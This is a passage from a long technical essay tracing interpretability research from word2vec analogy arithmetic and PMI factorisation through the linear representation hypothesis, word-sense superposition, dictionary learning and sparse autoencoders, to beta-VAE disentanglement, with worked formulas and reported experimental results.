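4. Answer with the most similar word, leaving out the three words in the question.

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig do not mention leaving out the question words when they describe the method, but both word2vec papers mention it in parentheses.

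On 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", the best recurrent-network vectors answered 39.6% correctly. An older method that compresses a table of word counts reached 16.5% at best, and guessing would get a small fraction of one percent. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues then built a larger test with 8,869 semantic questions (capitals, currencies, family words) and 10,675 syntactic ones. They compared models with 640-dimensional vectors, all trained on the same data:

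| Model | Semantic questions, % correct | Syntactic questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9 | 36 |
| Feedforward network of Bengio's type | 23 | 53 |
| Continuous bag-of-words (predicts a word from the average of its neighbours) | 24 | 64 |
| Skip-gram | 55 | 59 |

Training on 6 billion words with 1,000 dimensions raised skip-gram's total accuracy to 65.6%. The scoring is strict, because a synonym of the right answer counts as wrong, but the 19,544 questions cover only 14 relationships, and the researchers produced them by pairing up entries from short lists. One list of 68 American cities and their states supplied about 2,500 questions. Given "Japan is to sushi", the 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors gave bratwurst for Germany but mistakenly gave tapas for France.

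Averaging the difference over ten example pairs instead of using one raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. This suggests that a single pair gives a noisy estimate of a shared direction, and that averaging removes some of what is specific to the individual words. Researchers looking for directions in language models still often subtract matched pairs and average the results.

### Why word vectors have parallel differences

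Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what skip-gram with negative sampling is computing. Suppose a text contains N neighbouring pairs in all. The words w and c occur in N(w) and N(c) of them and occur together in N(w, c). Training then meets (w, c) as a real pair N(w, c) times, and as a random pair about k·N(w)·N(c)/N times. Writing x for the dot product u(c)·v(w), the part of the objective that depends on this pair is

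N(w, c)·log σ(x) + k·(N(w)·N(c)/N)·log σ(−x)

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

x = log[N(w, c)·N / (N(w)·N(c))] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If a pair is eight times as common as chance predicts and k = 5, the best dot product is log 8 − log 5, or about 0.47. Skip-gram therefore approximates a large table of PMI values by the products of two sets of short vectors, which is a matrix factorisation. The match is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every entry and the random words follow plain word frequencies.

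Parallel differences follow if one more condition holds. Suppose that for every context word c, the ratio p(c | king)/p(c | queen) equals p(c | man)/p(c | woman). "She", for example, would be rarer near "king" than near "queen" by the same factor as near "man" compared with "woman". Taking logarithms, PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) equals PMI(man, c) − PMI(woman, c), because everything that depends only on c cancels out. If dot products equal PMI up to a constant, then

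[v(king) − v(queen) − v(man) + v(woman)]·u(c) = 0 for every c

If the context vectors span the space, a vector whose dot product with each of them is zero must itself be zero, so v(king) − v(man) + v(woman) = v(queen).

Real text satisfies these conditions only approximately. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) sets out when the arithmetic should work, and Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, proved the linear relationship with explicit error terms. The arithmetic does not require a neural network. Levy and Goldberg represented each word by its sparse, uncompressed row of the PMI table and improved on skip-gram in one of two analogy tasks. Skip-gram still did better on analogies than singular value decomposition, the standard way of compressing the table, and Levy and Goldberg conjectured that this is because skip-gram gives more weight to frequent pairs.

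*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains why the ratios should match by assuming that each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and that each attribute influences the word's neighbours independently of the others. The co-occurrence of two words, relative to chance, is then a product with one factor per attribute. The logarithm of this product is a sum in which each attribute has its own term and its own direction. Changing only the "feminine" attribute therefore moves any word's vector by the same step, whatever its other attributes are, so analogies hold exactly once the vectors have enough dimensions for all the attributes.

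The model also explains the odd earlier finding that "king − man + woman" still works after someone deletes every sentence containing both members of a masculine–feminine pair. With d = 8 there are 256 possible words, and the deleted pairs account for only one in 256 entries of the table. The masculine–feminine direction comes from how "king" and "queen" relate to all other words, and hardly at all from how often they appear together. Korchinski and colleagues confirmed on Wikipedia text that deleting the pairs barely reduces accuracy. In simulations, the analogies still worked after more than 97% of the table was removed. The model's assumption that attributes act independently is an idealisation, and the researchers mention words with several meanings, such as "bank", as one complication.

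### What the analogy test measures

The success rate of the analogy test overstates how parallel the differences are. If all vectors have length 1, ranking words by their similarity to y is the same as ranking them by

cos(x, king) − cos(x, man) + cos(x, woman)

where x is the candidate answer. *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (2014), by the same Levy and Goldberg, pointed out this equivalence. A candidate can score well simply by being similar to "king" and "woman". Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had themselves noted that their measure resembled an earlier one built from such similarities.

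Leaving out the question words matters for the same reason. Suppose that "king" has a similarity of 0.3 with "man" and 0.2 with "woman", while "queen" has 0.65 with "king", 0.2 with "man" and 0.35 with "woman". (These numbers are invented, but not unusual for word vectors.) "Queen" scores 0.65 − 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.8. "King" scores 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9 and would win if it were allowed. The subtraction has barely moved the point away from "king", and "queen" wins as the nearest permitted neighbour. The linguist Tal Linzen argued in 2016 that the test therefore doesn't separate consistent differences from irrelevant facts about which words lie close together. He proposed simple baselines, such as always answering with the nearest neighbour of one of the question words.

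Accuracy also depends on which relationships are tested. GloVe, another popular set of word vectors, reached 75% on one set of analogy questions but less than 30% on a broader set called BATS, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026).

The objections weaken the evidence from the test but don't refute the underlying claim. In 2020 Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar replaced the nearest-neighbour search with measures of whether the differences between word vectors agree. They accepted that the standard test is flawed, but still found real regularities in several popular sets of word vectors. Korchinski and colleagues define accuracy without leaving out any words, and their idealised model still reaches 100%.

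### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts correspond to directions had by then spread from word vectors to large language models, mostly without a precise definition. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three different meanings in use:

- Subspace: the differences between matched pairs, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all point the same way.
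- Measurement: a linear readout of the activations can predict the value of the concept.
- Intervention: adding a fixed vector to the activations changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Park and colleagues connect the three meanings for the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and each possible next word y has a vector γ(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), which is the same form as in skip-gram. A concept, in their definition, is anything that can vary in isolation, and they specify it by pairs of words that differ only in that respect. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", then

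log[P(queen)/P(king)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

If all male–female pairs differ along one direction, that direction also serves as a linear readout for every pair, so the subspace meaning implies the measurement meaning. Park and colleagues call concepts that can vary independently of each other, such as gender and language, causally separable. To change only gender, one adds to λ(x) a vector that has a positive dot product with the gender direction and a zero dot product with the directions of concepts that are causally separable from gender.

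It would be convenient if the two vectors, the one for reading and the one for intervening, were the same. In general they are not, because the ordinary geometry of the space is arbitrary. The same invertible transformations that deprive word vectors of a privileged basis can also turn two perpendicular concept directions into directions 45 degrees apart, without any change in the model's behaviour. Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product, a generalised dot product, under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They call it the causal inner product and estimate it as

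⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ·Cov(γ)⁻¹·b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the vocabulary. The choice rests on the assumption that a random word's value for one concept reveals little about its value for a separable one. Under this inner product the reading and intervening vectors coincide.

They tested this on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and projected the pair's difference onto it. The differences lined up with the direction much better than those of 100,000 random word pairs did, for every concept except "thing to part". This method avoids the main objection to the analogy test because it uses no nearest-neighbour search. It is also easier to pass than the analogy test, because the differences only have to line up better than random ones do.

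The directions also worked for measurement and intervention. The French–Spanish direction, which came from word pairs, separated French from Spanish passages of Wikipedia, while the male–female direction did not. The model's most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". Adding a small multiple of the male–female vector made "queen" the most likely, and a larger multiple pushed "king" out of the top five.

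Their evidence for the causal inner product itself is less convincing. Most pairs of the 27 concepts are nearly perpendicular, as the theory predicts, but so are random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.016. Lee and colleagues cite work by Golechha and others showing that rescaling by the covariance can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular, with no causally separable concepts involved. The LessWrong forum post *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* raises a similar objection. These objections do not affect the results on aligned pairs and on changing "king" to "queen".

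### When training produces linear directions

The analogy literature explains directions in word vectors through co-occurrence counts. For language models, the best-known theory is by Jiang and colleagues (2024). As *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) summarises it, they argue that training to predict the next word and gradient descent's bias towards certain solutions together promote linear representations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes a related "all-or-none" theorem from 2024. Under certain conditions, a linear property of this kind holds either in all models that assign the same probabilities to every text or in none of them, so whether it holds depends on the predictions, not on accidents of training.

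Lee and colleagues point out that the analyses by Park and by Jiang both assume that the vector λ(x) feeds directly into the choice of the next word, which is true only of the last layer. Most attempts to read or steer a model use its middle layers, where these theorems do not apply.

Merullo and colleagues (2025) found linear representations in the models GPT-J and OLMo for relationships whose members often occur together in text, such as country and capital. They found none for rarer combinations, such as company and chief executive. This fits the idea that directions reflect the statistics of text, but it seems at odds with the finding that word analogies survive the deletion of all the relevant pairs. One possible explanation is that the words in frequent pairs also appear in many informative contexts in the training text. The two findings come from different kinds of models, though,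 and settling the matter would take a direct experiment.

When researchers fail to find a direction for a feature, they may have looked for the wrong feature. In a network trained on records of Othello games, linear readouts could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead tested whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99% in a middle layer.

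A direction can also change its meaning with the context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examines conversations in which a model's answers to questions change. The model's internal representation of those questions along a dimension such as factuality could flip as well, even when the conversation was made up and replayed as if the model had taken part in it. A direction found from isolated examples may therefore give the wrong reading later in a long conversation.

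These results make it hard to say what would refute the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples contradict the strong version. For instance, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, but accepts that linear directions can approximate some human-interpretable features. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, since a single example confirms it regardless of how many other features are not directions. Lee and colleagues propose that every claim should name the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly describes a family of hypotheses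 that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Despite this ambiguity, use of the term has grown from 11 new papers in 2023 to 447 in 2025, by Lee and colleagues' count.

### Relationships chosen in advance

Word2vec learns its vectors from unlabelled text, but finding a direction in them requires labelled pairs. Subtracting "man" from "woman" gives a gender direction, but choosing that pair requires already knowing that the words differ in gender. Hinton needed no pairs, but he had only six units to inspect and knew the family trees. People also chose the 14 relationships in the word2vec test and the 27 concepts in Park's. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues later extended the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and estimated vectors for more than 900 of them, taken from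 WordNet, an existing dictionary of word relations. Even a perfect score on such a list would give no information about features that are not on it.

None of these tests measures how many features the vectors hold, and the theories effectively assume that there are few. In Korchinski's model, the analogies become perfect once there are at least as many dimensions as attributes, so that attributes never have to share dimensions. The causal inner product makes a similar but stronger assumption, because it requires all causally separable concepts to be perpendicular, and a space with d dimensions has room for at most d perpendicular directions. If a model represents more than d concepts that can all vary independently, no causal inner product exists for them. Bau's course notes contrast Park and colleagues, who expect independent features to be perpendicular once the geometry is right, with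 Elhage and colleagues, who start from features that outnumber the dimensions and ask how to list them all.

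## Several word senses stored in one vector

Word2vec gives each word a single vector, however many meanings the word has. "Tie" can be an article of clothing, a drawn match or the act of knotting something, and its one vector has to reflect the words found around it in all three uses. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the senses simply add up. Imagine that someone labelled every "tie" in a large body of text by its meaning, so that training produced separate vectors for tie₁, tie₂ and tie₃. The claim is that the ordinary vector lies close to a weighted sum of these, with no negative weights:

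v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃)

Elhage and colleagues call the 2018 journal paper by Arora and colleagues the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) trace the word to Smolensky (1990), who called a representation superpositional if the pattern for "A and B" is the sum of the patterns for A and B. A code with at least as many dimensions as features can meet that definition, as Thorpe's compositional code does. Hinton's word-set calculation stored four words per unit, but the designer chose the patterns. Arora and colleagues looked for overlapping features in trained vectors, without knowing the features beforehand.

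### Why the senses add up

Their explanation uses a simplified model of how text is generated, from their earlier paper *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015). The model assumes that every point in a text has a discourse vector c, which represents the current topic. This vector drifts slowly, so neighbouring words come from similar topics, and words whose vectors have a larger dot product with c are more likely to appear. In this model, the PMI of two words is roughly proportional to the dot product of their vectors, in line with Levy and Goldberg's analysis of skip-gram.

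For ambiguous words, Arora and colleagues changed the model slightly. Each window of n words now has one discourse vector, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Each word w appears in the window with probability proportional to exp(c·v(w)). If all you know about a window is that it contains w, your best estimate of its topic is

(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v(w)

where I is the identity matrix. If you know all n words, the best estimate is

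(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ (v(w₁) + ... + v(wₙ))

The average of the full-window estimates, taken over all windows that contain w, must equal the estimate from w alone. Solving for v(w) gives

v(w) ≈ A · (average of the word vectors in windows that contain w)

The matrix A depends on Σ and n but is the same for every word.

The windows around "tie" can be grouped by sense into clothing, sports and knot windows. The average over all of them is the average of the three group averages, each weighted by its group's share of the occurrences. Multiplying by A preserves weighted averages, so the same weights apply to the vectors. If 60% of the occurrences were about clothing, 30% about sports and 10% about knots, the weights would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

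The matrix A is needed in practice because it shrinks the directions of very common words relative to the rest. Arora and colleagues clustered the contexts of the word "access" and looked up the words closest to each cluster's centre. For one cluster these were "and", "a", "to" and "the" before multiplication by A, and "access", "accessible", "allowing" and "provide" afterwards. They also estimated A from two thirds of the vocabulary and used it to predict the vectors of the remaining words from their contexts. The predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96 with the real GloVe vectors, compared with about 0.58 without A.

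### Merging words on purpose

Arora and colleagues tested the claim with artificial ambiguous words, because nobody has labelled every "tie" in Wikipedia with its sense. They trained word vectors on Wikipedia, picked random pairs of words, and replaced every occurrence of either word in a pair with one invented word. This pseudoword has two known senses, each with a vector from the first round of training. The researchers then trained vectors for the pseudowords, held the other vectors fixed, and compared the results with the frequency-weighted sum that the theory predicts.

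The table gives the results for GloVe and for Arora and colleagues' own embedding method. The error is the squared distance between the trained and the predicted vector, divided by the squared length of the predicted one.

| Pairs merged | Cosine, GloVe | Error, GloVe | Cosine, own method | Error, own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
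| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Two random vectors in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06, so the directions agree well. The sum is still only an approximation, because an error of 0.29 means that the part the theory doesn't account for is about half as long as the predicted vector. The last row is an extreme case, because 30,000 pairs cover about 90% of the vocabulary, so the contexts of most pseudowords consist of other pseudowords.

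Random pairs also differ from real ambiguous words, whose senses are often related. Arora and colleagues built a vector for each sense of a real word from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, then measured how close the word's own vector was to the space spanned by its sense vectors. The cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76 for three embedding methods, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector and the space spanned by three others. This is the only one of these tests to use real senses, but it is weaker evidence, because vectors built from texts about a word would lie near that word's vector whether or not it was a sum of its sense vectors.

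### Dictionary learning

The equation for "tie" does not determine the sense vectors by itself, because a vector can be written as a weighted sum of others in infinitely many ways, even when the weights are known. Arora and colleagues got around this by considering all words at once. The direction for a clothing topic should have a large dot product with "shoe", "jacket" and the clothing sense of "tie", so it can stand in for that sense. A few thousand such directions might be enough for the whole vocabulary, with each word using only a few.

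Finding them is a dictionary learning problem. Given the word vectors and two whole numbers k and m, the task is to find m directions A₁, ..., Aₘ of length 1, and weights α(w, j), that minimise

the sum over all words w of ‖v(w) − (α(w,1)A₁ + ... + α(w,m)Aₘ)‖²

with at most k non-zero weights per word. The set of directions is the dictionary. It is overcomplete if m is larger than the number of dimensions.

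An overcomplete dictionary is useful because k limits the number of nonzero weights. Take two dimensions and the directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2a + 1.6b and also 0.6a + 0.8b + c. With k = 1, the only exact answer is 2c. With k = 2, the limit would not help, because any two of the three directions can produce every point in the plane. The method therefore needs k to be much smaller than the number of dimensions.

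Both the directions and the weights are unknown, so the standard algorithms alternate between them. Arora and colleagues used one called k-SVD, which starts from an initial guess at the directions and repeats two steps:

1. Keep the directions fixed and find sparse weights for each vector. The best choice is too expensive to compute exactly, so a common shortcut takes the direction with the largest dot product, subtracts its contribution, looks for the best direction for what remains, and continues until it has used k directions.
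2. Keep fixed which vectors use which directions, and improve the directions one by one. For each direction, collect the vectors that use it, subtract what the other directions contribute to them, and replace the direction with the one that best fits the remainders.

Dictionary learning with k = 1 and every weight fixed at 1 is ordinary k-means clustering, in which each vector belongs to one cluster and each centre moves to the mean of its members. With larger k and free weights, a vector can belong to several clusters to different degrees. Many later researchers replaced the strict limit k with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which makes the first step, finding the weights, a convex problem and so easier to solve. Neither version is guaranteed to find the true directions, which is a question of identifiability.

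The method comes from research on vision. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale, and Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether a general principle could explain this. They described an image as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are small image patterns, and minimised

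(squared reconstruction error) + λ · (sum of S(aᵢ/σ) over all weights aᵢ)

where σ is a scaling constant and S is a function such as |x| or log(1 + x²). Such functions make it cheaper to concentrate activity than to spread it. With S = |x| and σ = 1, the weights (1, 0) cost 1, while (0.71, 0.71), which have the same total energy, cost 1.42.

For each image, Olshausen and Field's program first found the best weights and then adjusted the basis functions slightly to reduce the average cost. On artificial images made from known components, it recovered the components even when they overlapped. They then trained 192 basis functions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery. After about 400,000 patches, most of the functions had become small oriented edges, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. Principal component analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions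 of greatest variance, does not produce such localised patterns.

The 192 functions were fewer than the 256 pixels, but the method also allowed for overcomplete sets, which were the focus of Olshausen and Field's *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). They were asking how neurons might encode an image sparsely. Arora and colleagues started with an existing dense code and used the same mathematics to find the sparse code behind it.

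### Atoms of discourse

Arora and colleagues ran k-SVD on 300-dimensional word vectors trained on three billion words of Wikipedia. They called the resulting directions atoms of discourse. About 2,000 atoms, with at most five per word, worked best, so there were nearly seven times as many directions as dimensions.

The researchers chose the number of atoms by running the algorithm several times from different starting points. Many atoms from one run very closely matched atoms from another, and merging the two sets without duplicates gave a set of about the same size. They limited each word to five atoms because a vector holds limited information. The squared weights of a word's atoms add up to roughly the squared length of its vector, so with more atoms some weights become too small to tell from noise. The researchers discarded about 100 atoms that had no clear meaning.

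These are the five atoms for "tie", each described by the words nearest to it:

| Nearest words | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat, skirt, sleeved, pants | clothing |
| season, teams, winning, league, finished, championship | sports competitions |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser, clinching, scoreless, replay | drawn matches |
| wires, cables, wiring, electrical, wire, cable | wiring |
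| operatic, soprano, mezzo, contralto, baritone, coloratura | opera singing |

The opera atom is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues note that the last one or two atoms of a word are often wrong. Two of the others cover the sporting sense, and none clearly covers knots. For "spring", three of the five atoms relate to the season (months and years, flowers, and weather), one to car suspension and one to streams. The atoms are topics in which a word occurs, and they match dictionary senses only loosely. Arora and colleagues say that 2,000 atoms are too coarse, since English has far more word senses.

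### A police line-up for senses

Arora and colleagues devised a test, which they called the police line-up, to compare the method with people. They took 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in total in WordNet, and college students described each sense with eight related words. The list for one sense of "bat" included "nocturnal", "wing" and "cave", and the list for another included "cricket" and "baseball". The person or program sees a word and 20 senses, some of which belong to other words, and has to pick out the word's own senses.

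When the program returned four senses per word, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Choosing at random would give about 18% and 20%. The program did about as well as the non-native English speakers among the human participants, who were graduate students in science and engineering in the United States.

Because the atoms were too coarse, the program's score also relied on the similarity between each candidate sense and the word's whole vector, which requires no decomposition. On a standard test in which a program must group texts by the sense of a word, the method with two groups scored higher than the strongest competitor on one measure (58.6 against 57.1) and lower on the other (6.1 against 7.3). These results are still respectable for a method that used only finished word vectors.

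### From word vectors to transformer activations

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues had already applied sparse coding to word vectors in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), which Arora and colleagues cite as an inspiration. They turned 300-dimensional vectors into vectors of 3,000 numbers, more than 90% of them zero. The sparse vectors scored 4.2 points higher on average across a set of language tasks and were easier to interpret. In one test of interpretability, a judge saw four words that ranked high on one dimension and an intruder that ranked low, such as "identity" among "naval", "industrial", "technological" and "marine". Judges spotted the intruder 57% of the time for the original vectors and 71% for the sparse ones, and agreement between judges rose from 70% to 77%. Faruqui and colleagues wanted more useful vectors that resembled linguists' categories. Arora and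 colleagues made the stronger claim that the dense vector is a sum of senses, which the pseudoword experiment tests directly.

Goh (2016), in *Decoding The Thought Vector*, extended the idea to deeper networks. A thought vector is the list of numbers in the narrow middle of a network, between the part that processes the input and the part that produces the output. Goh compared its atoms to tags. Each input has only a few tags from a long list, so a short vector can hold them all. He applied k-SVD to a network that reconstructs photographs of faces and to one that captions images. In the face network, adding an atom to a vector changed the lighting, the angle of the head or the facial hair.

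The atoms also helped to explain errors. The captioning network described a picture of a keyboard and Lego figures without mentioning the figures. The picture's vector contained one atom for keyboards and another for skateboarders, apparently standing for the figures, but the part of the network that writes sentences left the skateboarders out. Goh could not explain why another atom, which seemed to count up to four, also turned aeroplanes into knives.

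*Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used dictionary learning to split the word vector for "apple" into technology, fruit, dessert and organism. Without being given any word pairs, the method also found a few directions for each of the 14 relationships in the word2vec analogy test, such as "female" or "superlative". Adding the "female" direction to "king" led to "queen". Dictionary learning can therefore find directions that the analogy researchers had to specify in advance. People still had to interpret each direction by reading the words that used it most, and just under 10% of the directions made no sense to them.

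Two years later, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the same approach to BERT, a transformer language model with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. They objected that supervised probes, which test activations for a chosen property, can only confirm structure that researchers already expect. Each layer of BERT adds to the output of the layer before, so they learned a single dictionary for all layers and followed each direction through the network. They allowed only positive weights and gave frequent words less influence, so that "the" and "a" would not dominate.

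The static vector for "tie" mixes all the word's senses in the same proportions wherever it appears. BERT gives a word a different vector in each sentence, so the network can use the context to work out the intended sense. One of Yun's directions responded to "left". In the input layer, its strongest examples mixed several senses, including "left hand" and "left his family", but by layer 4 they all meant "departed". A classifier that used only this direction's weight at layer 4 could tell the verb from other uses with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.5%. A version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech reached 96.3%. This one word was chosen as an illustration, so it shows what such a direction can do, but not how often directions separate senses this well.

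One of the less expected directions responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples had this form at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Yun and colleagues also edited the input for a direction that responded to strings of adjectives. Its weight was 9.5 for the original sentence, 8.2 when they made all the adjectives negative, 6.2 when they made them neutral, and zero for an unrelated sentence.

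Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did dictionary learning on a one-layer transformer with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to produce the sparse weights in a single pass. Ambiguous words have since become a test for sparse autoencoders too. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, collected 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" in "outer space" and in the space between someone's teeth. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. In a good autoencoder, the most active feature should be the same for both sentences when the meanings match and different when they don't. Newer designs that reconstruct activations more accurately for a given sparsity did worse on this test than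 the basic design.

### Why a network would store features this way

By 2016 researchers were already modeling word vectors as sparse combinations of more directions than there were dimensions, and they had an algorithm for recovering those directions. Arora's theory explains why a word's senses add up in its vector, but the explanation rests on the statistics of text. A word's vector reflects an average over its contexts, so the vector for a word used in both clothing and sports contexts is a weighted sum of the vectors for the two senses. This argument would hold even with only ten topics in 300 dimensions. It therefore does not explain why a network would represent more features than it has dimensions, or how much harm the overlap between them would do.

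Word2vec never has to separate the senses of a word, because it only takes the dot product of the word's vector with the vector of a possible neighbour. The dot product of "tie" with "shirt" is the weighted sum of the dot products for each sense of "tie", so the clothing sense contributes without any step that picks it out. In a deep network, however, later layers may need to act on one feature and ignore the others that share its dimensions.

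Goh ended his essay by asking whether the sparse structure comes from the data or from the network's design, how it emerges in training, and whether the second half of the network might itself perform a kind of sparse decoding. Yun and colleagues likewise wrote that it is "still mysterious" why BERT represents some of the patterns they found.

Bricken and colleagues chose sparse autoencoders partly because they scale to very large datasets. They also worried that older algorithms such as k-SVD might be so strong that they recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot read. The Stanford AI Lab has since described a version of k-SVD that runs about 10,000 times faster and matches sparse autoencoders on all six measures of a standard benchmark. This removes most of the objection about scale. It doesn't settle whether the network can read the features k-SVD finds, because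 two methods can score equally well on reconstruction and interpretability whether or not the network uses the directions they find.

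## Beta-VAE and the attempt to give each factor its own dimension

Arora, Goh and Yun all looked for features in networks that were already trained. Disentanglement researchers wanted to train networks that would not need this analysis, because each property of the data would already have its own dimension. The goal comes from *Representation Learning*, a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) of how networks learn features. They assumed that several underlying causes, called factors of variation, generate the data and tend to change independently of each other. An image, for example, results from the light sources, the shapes of the objects and the materials of their surfaces. These interact in complicated ways, and the shadow of one object on another can look like the edge of a third. A good representation would separate the factors.

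Many researchers at the time were looking for invariant features, which do not change with details irrelevant to the task. Bengio and his coauthors objected that it is often hard to know in advance what will be relevant, especially if several tasks use the same features. They recommended disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. But they knew of no training objective for separating factors that was as clear as minimising a classifier's errors.

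Their list of general assumptions about the world included sparsity, but the best-known disentanglement methods relied mainly on another assumption from the list, that there are several independent factors.

### The variational autoencoder

Most of these methods modify the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* as an efficient way to fit probabilistic models with hidden variables. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. A VAE also adds noise to the code:

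1. The encoder reads an input x and produces two numbers for each dimension j of the code, a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ.
2. The code is zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, where each εⱼ is a separate random draw from a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1).
3. The decoder, a second network, turns z into a probability distribution over possible inputs, such as the probability that each pixel is white.
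4. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures reconstruction, and is high if the decoder gives the original input a high probability. In the second term, q(z|x) is the Gaussian distribution from which step 2 draws the code, and p(z) is the prior, a standard Gaussian in every dimension. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only if they are the same. Here it has a simple formula:

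KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input adds nothing to the KL divergence, but it carries no information about the input. For an input where μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the dimension adds about 2.3, and each further halving of σ adds about 0.7. Training therefore makes a dimension precise only if this improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the larger penalty.

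### Raising the penalty

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the penalty by a constant β:

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. They derived the formula from a constrained problem, in which the network must reconstruct its input as well as possible while keeping the KL term below a limit. They argued that a tight limit forces the network to find an efficient code. Because the prior also favours independent dimensions, such a code should give each factor its own dimension if independent factors generated the data.

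The best β depends on the data and the architecture, so it can't be calculated. Higgins and colleagues used 4 for simple shapes, 5 for images of chairs, 20 for faces rendered in 3D and 250 for photographs of celebrities. If β is too low or too high, the code is entangled, meaning that single dimensions mix several factors. A high β also tends to blur the reconstructions, and factors that change only a few pixels may disappear from the code. Training uses no labels, but choosing β requires either labels for some of the factors or a person to look at the results, so the method isn't completely unsupervised.

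### dSprites and traversals

Measuring disentanglement requires data with known factors. Higgins and colleagues generated a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels for every combination of three shapes (heart, oval and square), 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 rotations, for a total of 737,280 images. This dataset, now known as dSprites, became a standard test.

Their β-VAE had a code with ten dimensions. They examined each dimension with a traversal, in which they encoded an image, moved that dimension from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and decoded each step into a picture. One dimension moved the shape horizontally, one moved it vertically, one changed its size and two rotated it. The two rotation dimensions appeared to encode the sine and cosine of the angle, and their values repeated four times per full turn for the square, twice for the oval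 and once for the heart. The researchers describe no dimension for shape. In an ordinary VAE, one dimension learned rotation and each of the others mixed at least two factors.

Traversals were also the only evidence of disentanglement for data without known factors. On images of chairs, the β-VAE learned separate dimensions for viewing angle, width and leg style. Its decoder could produce an armchair with the base of an office chair, a combination missing from the training data. Olah describes this benefit of composition.

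### The beta-VAE metric

Traversals are hard to compare across models, so Higgins and colleagues also proposed a score:

1. Pick a factor at random, such as size.
2. Generate a pair of images with the same size and random values for all other factors.
3. Encode both images and take the absolute difference of their codes in each dimension.
4. Average these differences over many such pairs.
5. Train a linear classifier to tell from the averages which factor was fixed. Its accuracy is the score.

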